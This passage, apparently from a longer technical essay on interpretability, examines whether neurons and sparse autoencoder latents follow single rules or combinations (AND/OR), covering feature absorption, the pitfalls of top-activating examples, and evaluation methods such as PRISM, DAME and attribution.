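In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In*, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata looked again at the images that excite neuron 4e:55, asked what one thing they might all show, and decided it was a V shape. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

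Other images support the V-shape reading. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that it fires on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples are stronger evidence than the original cats and cars, because "cat or car" gives no reason to expect a response to flames. The V-shape reading also has to explain the cat legs on the 2020 list.

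If this reading is right, the neuron follows one rule, and it was a mistake to treat it as the textbook example of a mixture. Later units could combine its output with other features, so that a V shape with fur suggests a cat and a V shape with shiny metal suggests a car.

Cammarata goes further and argues that most apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new cases that resemble its old ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The first and last have almost nothing in common, but "iy" resembles "diy" in spelling and "do it yourself" resembles it in meaning. The three therefore form a chain but share no single property.

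The statistics depend heavily on how one counts such chains. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, whereas an automated method in 2023 had explained only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Mowshowitz warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures as like for like.

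According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The objection seems fair for "iy" and "do it yourself". Someone who wants to know what the network has just read would need to distinguish them, and an explanation of how the neuron came to respond to both doesn't help with that. The V-shape neuron supports Cammarata's view better, because one description covers all its known cases and also identifies which images should not activate it.

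Nanda also worries that a correct description of one neuron's inputs could miss part of the neuron's role. In an example given by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

### Why an SAE might learn "red square"

An AND can be misleading too. Suppose a network represents colours and shapes separately, with one direction for red, another for square, and so on. An SAE could learn a latent for each colour and each shape. But it could also learn a latent for "red square", even if the network doesn't treat red squares as a category of their own.

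Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, explains why training might prefer the second option. An SAE's training loss typically adds two things together, the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total activation of the latents. The penalty is there to keep most latents silent. For an input that contains a red square, the two kinds of latents compare as follows, assuming that red and square have strength 1 and perpendicular directions:

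| Latents the SAE has learned | Active latents | Total activation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" and "square" | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | exact |
| "red and square" | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | exact |

The total in the second row is 1.41 rather than 1 because SAE training usually fixes the length of each latent's output direction at 1, while the sum of the red and square directions has length √2. The combined latent still lowers the penalty by 29% with no loss of accuracy.

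This works only if the "red" and "square" latents do not fire on red squares, since otherwise the SAE would not be using fewer latents. Their rules therefore become (red ∧ not square) and (square ∧ not red), which leaves the SAE with three ANDs for two simple properties.

Combined latents can also keep an SAE from learning rarer features. Till imagines an SAE with three latents and three features, two of them common and one rare. The SAE can learn one latent per feature, or use the third latent for the two common features together and leave the rare one without a latent. With a penalty weight of 0.1, and the two common features present together on 20% of inputs, the second option gives a lower loss if the rare feature appears on fewer than about 1.2% of inputs.

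Adding latents doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a wider SAE has room for more combinations. A reader commented under Till's post that an SAE of unlimited width can achieve perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity. It could do this by giving every input its own latent. Each latent would then have a single, very long AND rule, and we would learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn by reading the input.

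Till thinks this explains a finding from Bricken and colleagues. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while their SAE with 16,384 latents had separate ones for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs might be getting closer to the network's real features, which could be finer still. On Till's account, the network has a feature for "the" and features for various topics, and the SAE joins them with AND. Till proposes checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematical prose.

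### Toy models with known features

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs learn such combinations, using a small network whose features they had chosen. There were two sets of two features, which we can think of as colors (red or blue) and shapes (square or circle). Each input had one color and one shape. The network compressed each input into two numbers, storing red and blue in opposite directions on one axis and square and circle in opposite directions on the other.

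The SAEs trained on those two numbers mostly learned directions halfway between the axes. These directions represent pairs of features, such as red and square or blue and circle. When the strengths of the two features always matched, only one of the five SAEs shown learned a latent for any individual feature. Changing the learning rate or the penalty weight didn't reliably help. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly.

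Anders and colleagues acknowledge that if colours never appear without shapes, then combinations like "red square" may be the natural features of this data, in which case the SAE has made no mistake. So they also tried inputs in which a single feature appeared alone 75% of the time. More of the SAEs found the single features, but many still learned pairs.

The penalty alone can't explain that last result. If every feature has strength 1, separate latents have an average total activation of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. The pair latents need a total of about 1.41 on every input, because a lone red has to be rebuilt from "red square" and "red circle". The penalty is therefore lower for separate latents in this case, and some of the SAEs may have got stuck on a worse solution during training.

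Till suggested adding a second penalty for latents with similar directions. Anders and colleagues tried it, but it didn't help, because the four diagonal directions are exactly as far apart as the four along the axes. A reader tested a similar penalty on a one-layer language model and found that it lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828. But that score doesn't measure whether the resulting latents were closer to the model's own features.

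The example with two colours and two shapes is also unusually favourable to combinations, because four latents can cover either all four combinations or all four single features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there are 200 single features and 10,000 combinations, and each combination is rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the single features when the sets are large, except perhaps where two particular features nearly always occur together.

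### Absorption

Some features imply others. For example, whenever the word "short" occurs, so does a word that starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs represent such hierarchies.

Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to fire on words starting with S. Its F1 score as a classifier for that property is 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word. Another latent, specific to variants of "short", fires instead. The first latent's rule is therefore closer to (starts with S ∧ not short) than to (starts with S). They call this absorption, because the specific latent has taken over a case that the general one would otherwise cover.

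The arithmetic resembles that of the red square. Let the general feature appear without the specific one with probability p₁₀, and let both appear with probability p₁₁. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the general feature's direction the specific latent has absorbed:

| Input | General latent | Specific latent | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
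| Both features | 1 − δ | 1 | 2 − δ |

Reconstruction is exact for every δ, because whatever the general latent stops contributing, the specific latent adds. The average total activation is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, which is lowest when δ = 1 and the general latent is completely silent on the specific cases. If the general feature appears on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25. (This proof lets the specific latent's output direction grow longer. With its length fixed at 1, the total for inputs with both features falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for the red square.)

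Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features at those frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When they made one feature appear only alongside the most common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the other feature was present.

Absorption can also be partial. With some variation in the general feature's strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had strength 1, and did not fire when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75.

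They also checked that the "short" latent carries spelling information. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to "starts with S" as the main latent's direction is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute similar amounts. Switching it off had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

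Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are entirely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

Zhang and colleagues question whether these cases are hierarchies. In an SAE with about 4,000 latents, they found that the latent for words starting with S tracked something more like "an s near the start". It missed 682 words that start with S. On 306 of these, a latent for the fragment "st" fired instead. That latent also fires on words that start with other letters, such as "estanding", so it isn't a special case of starting with S. Almost none of the absorbing latents they examined fired only on a subset of the general latent's inputs.

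They also found that the general latent's weighted sum was usually positive on the words it missed. The latent was set to zero on those words because this was a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the highest-scoring latents on each input, and other latents scored higher. In such cases "and not short" describes how the latents' scores compare, and inspecting the general latent's weights alone would not reveal it.

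A rule with "and not" isn't necessarily an artefact. The neuron for water that isn't blue has such a rule, and so do many of the attention features that Friedman and colleagues described. The rule (starts with S ∧ not short) is suspicious because the latent's output direction still means only "starts with S", and because the model still uses that property on "short" but gets it from another latent. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between what activates a latent and what it adds to the reconstruction could help detect absorption, although such mismatches may have other causes.

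### Replies from the one-rule side

Supporters of the one-rule view can accept the dog-head unit as a clean feature, since it has one rule if the input vocabulary includes "dog head". But they then give up the claim that logical form is what matters, because whether a unit counts as clean depends on the choice of vocabulary.

Their stronger reply, for cases that do seem unrelated, is that researchers can often find units that separate them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. Some polysemantic neurons split into features that were easier to interpret, and the SAEs also found curve detectors for orientations that earlier work had missed. The paper describes itself as a very early report and offers examples without a systematic test. It shows that some neurons can be split this way, but not how many, or whether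 later layers also treat the parts separately.

The one-rule side can blame the SAE for "red square" and "starts with S but not short", as Till and Chanin et al. mostly do. They compare the latents an SAE learns with the features it should have learned, and Till defines a true feature as one in its "most atomic form". They object that SAEs add unnecessary conditions to simple features, so they are hardly defending unions.

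If clean features are atomic, perhaps the Nobel unit, the opening example of an AND feature, should be two features, "Nobel" and "Peace". Whether it should be split depends on what the network does with the combination. If the effect of a red square on later layers is just the sum of the effects of red and square, a latent for the combination adds nothing. But "Nobel Peace" makes "Prize" a very likely next word, probably more likely than the sum of the effects of "Nobel" and "Peace" would predict. A network that needs such a combination has to compute it somewhere, as in the Universal-AND task, and a unit that computes it is not merely an artefact of a penalty.

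Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence about how often a combination of latents means something. They examined the tokens on which pairs of latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B both fired. A simple rule described these tokens well in 31% of cases, compared with 1–4% for tokens on which only one latent fired. For example, a latent for ancient names and another for outdated words overlapped on words about ancient and fossilised things. Other overlaps had no recognisable meaning, even when the two latents fired together 18 times as often as expected, so a frequent AND can be as meaningless as a union of unrelated things.

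### Meaning, use or brevity

Much of the disagreement comes from using different standards. One standard asks whether people can describe a unit as one thing, another asks whether the network uses it as one thing, and a third asks whether it helps to describe the network's activity briefly. The examples come out differently under each:

| Unit | Meaning | The network's use | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
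| Dog head, facing left or right | One feature | One, if later layers ignore direction | One |
| Neuron that fires on A or B, followed by different words | Two | One | One, if only one neuron is available |
| "Red square", where colours and shapes vary independently | Two | Two, if their effects simply add up | One latent per input, but many more latents in total |
| "Starts with S" but not "short" | Flawed | Flawed, since spelling needs the property on "short" too | Efficient |

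Counting active latents can make a description seem shorter than it is. With 100 equally common colours and 100 equally common shapes, picking out one of the 10,000 combinations takes about 13.3 bits of information. Naming the colour and the shape separately takes the same total, about 6.6 bits each. The combined latents seem to give a shorter description only because the sparsity penalty counts how many latents are active and ignores how many there are to choose from. If most red things are square, however, the combined description really is shorter. Absorption also shortens the description, because anyone who knows that the word is "short" already knows that it starts with S.

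Brevity doesn't clearly favour SAE latents over neurons either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. That removes one reason to prefer SAE latents, although some neurons in a small circuit could still have several unrelated meanings.

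Which standard to use depends partly on the task. Meaning matters most to someone who wants a deception detector, because they need a unit that fires on every case of deception and on nothing else. A latent with an unexplained exception could be dangerous there, however efficient it is. For tracing a circuit, how the network uses the unit seems the better standard, because the purpose is to find out which differences between inputs affect later computation. Looking at a unit's inputs alone can't settle that, and there is still little evidence about what later layers do with most of the units described here, including the dog-head detector.

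## What activations show about a unit's rules

The most direct way to tell an AND from an OR is to run the network on four kinds of text: texts with neither condition, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. An AND, a saturating OR and an additive unit give different patterns, as does a unit that detects just one of the conditions:

| Unit | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
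|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Saturating OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Detector for the second condition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is "both" minus "first only" minus "second only" plus "neither". It is positive when the two conditions together raise the activation by more than the sum of their separate effects.

If the unit fires on some texts in the "neither" column, where both conditions are absent, it has at least one more rule that nobody has found yet.

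Whether a unit fires can suggest a different rule from how strongly it fires. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) outputs 0 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is on, and 1.5 when both are. It fires on either condition, so it is an OR, but its interaction is +0.5, half that of an AND. A researcher who ignores activations below 0.6 would call it an AND.

Testing every combination of three conditions, each present or absent, requires eight kinds of text. Ten conditions require 1,024. Each kind also requires many examples, because the other words in any single text could raise or lower the unit's activation.

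Natural text seldom includes all four kinds. When two conditions are unrelated, texts that meet both are rare. If one passage in 10,000 mentions Socrates and nine in 10,000 mention Los Angeles, and the two are independent, about one passage in 11 million mentions both. When the conditions are closely linked, texts that meet only one are scarce. "Angeles" nearly always follows "Los", so finding it without "Los" requires looking for names like Port Angeles, a small city in Washington State.

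Researchers can write the missing texts themselves, but these may be unusual in other ways. If a unit doesn't activate on "Peace Nobel", the odd word order could be the reason.

### Word pairs with three of the four cells

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran something close to a four-cell test on 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". They started with 30.9 million pairs from a billion tokens of web text, kept the 11,614 that appeared at least 3,000 times and had enough examples of each word without the other, and then chose the 1,500 most strongly associated pairs.

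For each pair of words, they collected 1,600 texts with both words, 800 with only the first, 800 with only the second, and none with neither. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations of a few chosen units, to tell texts with both words from texts with only one. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text with both words above a random text with only one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

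In Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, probes needed several neurons to reach a mean AUC of 0.988. In each of the first six layers, probes averaged 0.85 to 0.89 with one neuron and 0.98 to 0.99 with eight. A single transcoder latent averaged 0.96 to 0.99.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then took the best single unit for each word pair and looked at the text that activated it most strongly in a large sample. That text contained the word pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents and 0.0% for neurons.

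Neurons can score well on the probe even though none of them is a detector for the pair, partly because AUC only measures ranking. An AND unit scores 1 on these texts, but so does an additive unit, which outputs 2 for the pair and 1 for either word alone, even though it fires on every text in the set. A detector for the second word alone scores 0.75, because it ranks the pair above half of the other texts and ties with the rest. Compared with these scores, the 0.85 to 0.89 for single neurons is less impressive than it sounds.

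A probe that reads several neurons can also combine their activations itself. If one neuron detects "public" and another detects "health", their sum is highest when both words are present, though neither neuron computes an AND. The linear readouts of Universal-AND have the same problem, since a weighted sum could extract a function that the network had never learned.

A neuron might fire on "public health" and on fifty unrelated phrases. Because the fourth cell is missing, the test set contains none of those phrases, so they cannot lower the score.

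Their comparison of two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B also suggests that the AUC is a poor predictor of what the strongest text contains. The two had similar AUCs, but the strongest text contained the word pair 21.7% of the time in one and 2.6% of the time in the other. The one with the higher rate was trained so that shorter versions of its list of latents also work on their own.

But the check on the strongest text can also miss a rule. A neuron that fires at 3 on "public health" and at 5 on something else fails the check, even though the word pair is one of its rules. The 0.0% therefore means that no chosen neuron responds most strongly to its word pair, but the pair could still be one disjunct among many. The transcoder result is better evidence for ANDs because most of those latents pass the check and also respond more strongly to the pair than to the single words, though some of them could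 still be additive.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most researchers collect the texts on which a unit fires most strongly, often ten or twenty, and look for what the texts have in common instead of running a four-cell test.

If one disjunct activates the unit more strongly than the others, it can fill the whole list of top-activating examples. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), where x₁ stands for Socrates and x₂ for Los Angeles. Every passage about Socrates gives at least 2, and a passage that mentions only Los Angeles gives 1. If the corpus has at least twenty passages about Socrates, the top twenty will all be about Socrates, even if thousands of other passages mention only Los Angeles.

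Researchers can also miss a disjunct because it is rare. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, describes a neuron in GPT-2 small that has a common behaviour and a rare one, with almost 50 times as many examples of the common one. At that ratio, a random sample of twenty examples has a 67% chance of including none of the rare kind. A sample needs about 150 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

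Foote dealt with this by keeping the first 100 examples that reached 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, instead of the 100 strongest, and then grouping them by which parts of the input had driven the neuron. This finds more behaviours but still misses any disjunct that never reaches 75% of the maximum.

The opposite mistake is to infer an AND that isn't there. An additive unit might give 1 for "Nobel", 1 for "Peace" and 2 for both. It fires on "Nobel Prize" and "Peace Corps", but if the corpus contains twenty passages with "Nobel Peace", those passages fill the list of top examples. The unit then looks the same as the earlier Nobel unit, which fires only when both words are present.

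When two conditions always occur together, a unit that detects only one of them looks like an AND. For example, the top examples for a unit that responds to "Angeles" alone will all contain "Los Angeles". Top examples are at best a sample of the inputs that contain both words, and telling an AND from a one-word detector requires inputs where one word is missing.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much the choice of examples matters. They showed a language model ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which unit another text belonged to. When the texts came from the top of each unit's range, the model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder latents. When they took one text from each tenth of the range, it was noticeably less accurate for neurons. We'd expect this if many neurons have one strong disjunct and several weaker ones, or if neurons'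 weaker activations are partly noise.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the classic warning about top examples in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT, an early language model from Google, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset with the highest value for a given neuron.

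The main example is neuron 221. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In a dataset of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have been confident in a clear explanation that missed the other two patterns.

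The neuron was not unusual. Two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held a neuron's top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

Different patterns in different datasets are not enough to establish that neuron 221 is an OR of three rules. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are weighted sums of the 768 numbers with random weights, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets for those directions. BERT is unlikely to have learned a separate list of rules for each random direction.

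In their explanation, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so if one question about a song scores high in some direction, its near neighbours do too, and they fill the top ten. The four datasets also occupy different regions of BERT's space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The highest-scoring sentence in each dataset therefore has different neighbours, which share a different theme. People's readiness to see patterns also contributes. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set on average, and another found 1.6.

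A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top-ten lists. Among the Quora questions, the 1% most unlike the rest filled 48% of the places, and one question about a Dr. Dre song appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

Merging the datasets wouldn't necessarily have helped. The range of activations for a neuron's top ten sentences in one dataset overlapped with the range for its top ten in another in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every sentence in one list scored higher than every sentence in the other, so a merged top ten would have contained only one of the two patterns.

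Bolukbasi and colleagues found signs of more general meaning when they looked at a neuron's whole activation range. They split the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though that would almost never happen by chance. Some neurons do respond to something consistent, but it usually differs from the pattern in their top ten sentences.

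### Sorting examples into groups

If one list of examples can contain several rules, a natural next step is to sort the examples before describing them. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, automated this in three steps:

1. Take 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a unit's activations.
2. Convert each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and divide the excerpts into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together.
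3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active words in brackets, and ask for a short label.

They also compute a polysemanticity score, which is the average similarity between the five labels. Despite the name, a low score means the unit is polysemantic.

One example is a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. Its labels included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. These labels may overlap, since "an hour" contains both a time period and an indefinite article.

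To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each one and checked whether those texts activated the unit more than 1,000 unrelated texts did. They did this for about 60 units in each of four models, and again measured success by AUC. The older methods in the comparison give each unit a single description:

| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Older method |
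|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column makes the method look better than it is, because it counts only the best of five attempts. The paper's own sanity checks measure this effect. With labels taken from other neurons, the best of five for the GPT-2 XL neurons still scored 0.65, slightly more than the older method's single description. With groups built from random sentences, the best of five scored 0.68. A fair baseline for the method's 0.85 is therefore about 0.65, and the improvement is still large. The averages in the two checks were 0.52 and 0.54, compared with 0.65 for the real labels.

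If a neuron had five rules and PRISM had identified them all, texts written for any of the five labels should activate it. An average score of 0.65, compared with a best of 0.85, suggests that in many neurons only some of the labels describe a rule. However, the test averages a unit's activation over a whole text, which could hide a rule that depends on one word.

The number of groups doesn't show how many rules a unit has, because Kopf and colleagues set k-means to return five groups for every unit. They leave other numbers to future work. If a unit has eight rules, some of them end up in the same group. If it has one rule, its examples are still split into five groups. Kopf and colleagues expect the five labels to be similar in that case, and for one unit nearly all five mentioned units of time.

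The grouping also depends on each excerpt's topic, which may have little to do with why the unit fired. Excerpts run to 512 tokens, so the examples for a unit that responds to semicolons might fall into groups about law, cooking and football. The bracketed words may help the labelling model identify the semicolons, but they don't guarantee that it will.

The polysemanticity score depends on those labels. For most models, the labels of a real unit were clearly more alike than five labels taken from different units. For Llama, the two sets were often about equally dissimilar. Llama's neurons may be extremely polysemantic, or the labels may be poor. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the average AUC was 0.52, close to the chance level of 0.5.

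These results describe a unit's highest activations. When Kopf and colleagues instead used excerpts from the lowest quarter of activations in GPT-2 XL, the best label scored 0.69 and the average label scored 0.53, hardly better than labels from other neurons.

### Clusters based on other neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski group a neuron's examples by the activity in the rest of the layer, which is closer to how the network represents the text. They began with a neuron in Gemma 3 4B that was active while the model translated the Russian word for "red". The neuron fires on "red", but also on "transparent", "visible", "display" and "redirect". They plotted its 4,096 strongest activations and coloured each one by the transcoder latent that was most active there. The examples for one latent were all the word "red", those for another were about transparency in the sense of openness and fairness,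 and those for a third were about appearance and visibility.

The output direction of one "red" latent was roughly a weighted sum of four neurons. The largest weight, 0.68, was on a neuron that fires on red things and on transparent things, and the next, 0.38, was on a neuron that fires on colour words. The sum could work as an AND, because if something is red or transparent and is also a colour, it is red.

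To see whether this was typical, they took 50 random neurons from the same layer. For each, they recorded which other neurons were active whenever it fired strongly, and used k-means to divide those firings into 16 clusters. Given ten examples from each of two clusters, a language model correctly identified which cluster a new example came from 93% of the time, against 50% by guessing. Given only the top examples of the four other neurons most closely tied to each cluster, it was right 76% of the time.

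These results fit the idea that neurons are ORs whose disjuncts can be told apart by their neighbours. But 16 is as arbitrary as five, and clusters can be easy to distinguish without being separate rules. For example, a neuron for Canadian cities could have one cluster for Toronto and another for Vancouver, which the language model could easily tell apart.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for signs that transcoder latents are ANDs of neurons. They counted how often a latent's closest neuron was among the layer's 128 most active when the latent fired. In one of their own transcoders, this happened 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was active 77% of the time. As they point out, these rates would also be well above chance if the latent were an OR of those neurons.

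The 64% counts somewhat against a strict AND, because in the other 36% of cases the latent fired without its closest neuron being among the 128. Settling the question would also require the other cells, including how often the latent does not fire when only one of the neurons is active.

### Rare rules and random samples

Any description of a unit needs to be checked on new text, and a careless check can miss a disjunct completely. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, by Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang, gives the example of a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no firings. On such a sample, the description "mentions of Socrates" correctly predicts no firings and gets a perfect score, even though it omits Los Angeles.

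Predicting the strength of each activation doesn't always distinguish a strong disjunct from a weak one. A common method divides the range from zero to the maximum activation into ten equal steps. If one outlier is ten times as strong as the rest, nearly all the other activations fall into the bottom step, whichever disjunct produced them.

Zhang and Wang propose a test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). A language model first reads the 20 sequences that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description of at most 15 words. It then gets three other sequences, one each from a high, a middle and a low group, and ranks them using only the description. A latent's score is the share of 20 such questions in which the model orders all three correctly. Guessing would give an average score of one in six.

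Every question includes texts that activate the latent, so a description can't succeed by always predicting no activation. If the text with high activation is about Los Angeles and the description mentions only Socrates, the model will probably put the texts in the wrong order.

A trial with 80 artificial latents compared each latent's correct description with one that swapped the strong and middling cases. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents. The method with equal steps did so for 67, and methods that use only whether a latent fired did so for at most 22.

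DAME still writes its descriptions from the top 20 sequences, so it has the same problems as other methods that use top examples. The high and middle groups also seem to consist of the 40 strongest sequences after those 20, so if a latent fires thousands of times, a weak disjunct might appear in neither group. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a good score does not indicate how many concepts a latent has. A bad score is ambiguous too, because the description may be vague or the ranking model may be weak. They used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for most of the experiments.

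### The most dominant latents

The "dominance" in DAME's name is a latent's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over many inputs. Dominance varies widely between latents. In SAEs with thousands of latents, the ten that fire most often typically account for 7.8% of the activation on any input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. An ordinary average over latents gives these ten no more weight than latents that hardly ever fire. Zhang and Wang therefore sorted the latents by dominance and scored each quarter separately in more than 600 SAEs.

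The most dominant quarter of latents did slightly worse, with 61.8% of questions fully correct against 64.1% for the other three quarters. About 65% of the SAEs showed a gap in this direction. The gap was largest, at five to six percentage points, in two designs that keep a fixed number of latents active. In two other designs, Gated and JumpReLU, the dominant latents did about one point better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect their settings left too many latents active in those two designs.

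The 2.3-point gap is small, and a low ranking score could have causes other than a union. For example, dominant latents might be harder to describe in 15 words. But the gap remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, when they compared latents that fire equally often, and when they used a much stronger model on six of the SAEs.

Their best evidence for unions comes from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where the true concepts are known and no language model judge is needed. In these SAEs, too, the firings of the most dominant latents were less often confined to a single concept. But the researchers chose how concepts occur together in the artificial data, so these results don't show how common unions are in real SAEs.

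They also found that dominant latents are more likely to have a near-duplicate, meaning another latent with almost the same output direction. In a typical SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent.

Two latents can fire on different text but have nearly the same effect on a model. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires around "the" and another around possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. Yet when Zhang and Wang added each latent's output direction to the model at places where neither was active, the two had nearly identical effects on its predictions. So although each latent's activations follow a fairly clean rule, their effects make the two look more like disjuncts of a single OR that the SAE has divided between two units.

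## What attributions show about a unit's rules

An attribution is an attempt to explain one firing of a unit by scoring how much each earlier unit contributed. An AND feature should have the same contributors every time. If one earlier unit detects "Nobel" and another detects "Peace", both should get credit at every firing. An OR feature should have different contributors at different firings, such as a Socrates unit in one passage and a Los Angeles unit in another.

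A researcher can look for these patterns by writing the scores for each firing as a list of numbers, called an attribution vector, and comparing the vectors from many firings. The vectors should all point in roughly the same direction for an AND feature and fall into groups for an OR feature.

A single attribution vector isn't enough to establish a unit's rule. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on one input because of an earlier feature for Polish surnames. We can't tell from that input alone whether English surnames would also make the feature fire, or whether Polish surnames always do.

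### Gradient times activation on small cases

A common attribution method multiplies an earlier unit's activation by the gradient, which is how fast the later unit's output rises as that activation rises. (Gradient-based methods for finding whole circuits use much the same score.) When a ReLU unit fires, the gradient for each input is just its weight, so the attribution is the weight times the input's activation. The small units from earlier sections give these results:

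| Unit | x₁, x₂ | Output | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive OR: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive OR | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive OR | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturating OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Saturating OR | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The fifth row uses 0.9 because the saturating OR has a corner at exactly 1, where its gradient is undefined.)

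In the first row, the credit adds up to 2, but the bias of −1 reduces the output to 1. The additive OR gives its inputs the same credit when both conditions hold. The two units differ only in their bias, which the attribution vector leaves out, so a researcher who sees only such firings can't tell them apart. A researcher can identify the OR from cases where just one condition holds, because it still fires and the vectors then differ.

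The bias can also make the scores misleadingly large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. An input of 10.1 produces an output of only 0.1, yet the input gets a credit of 10.1.

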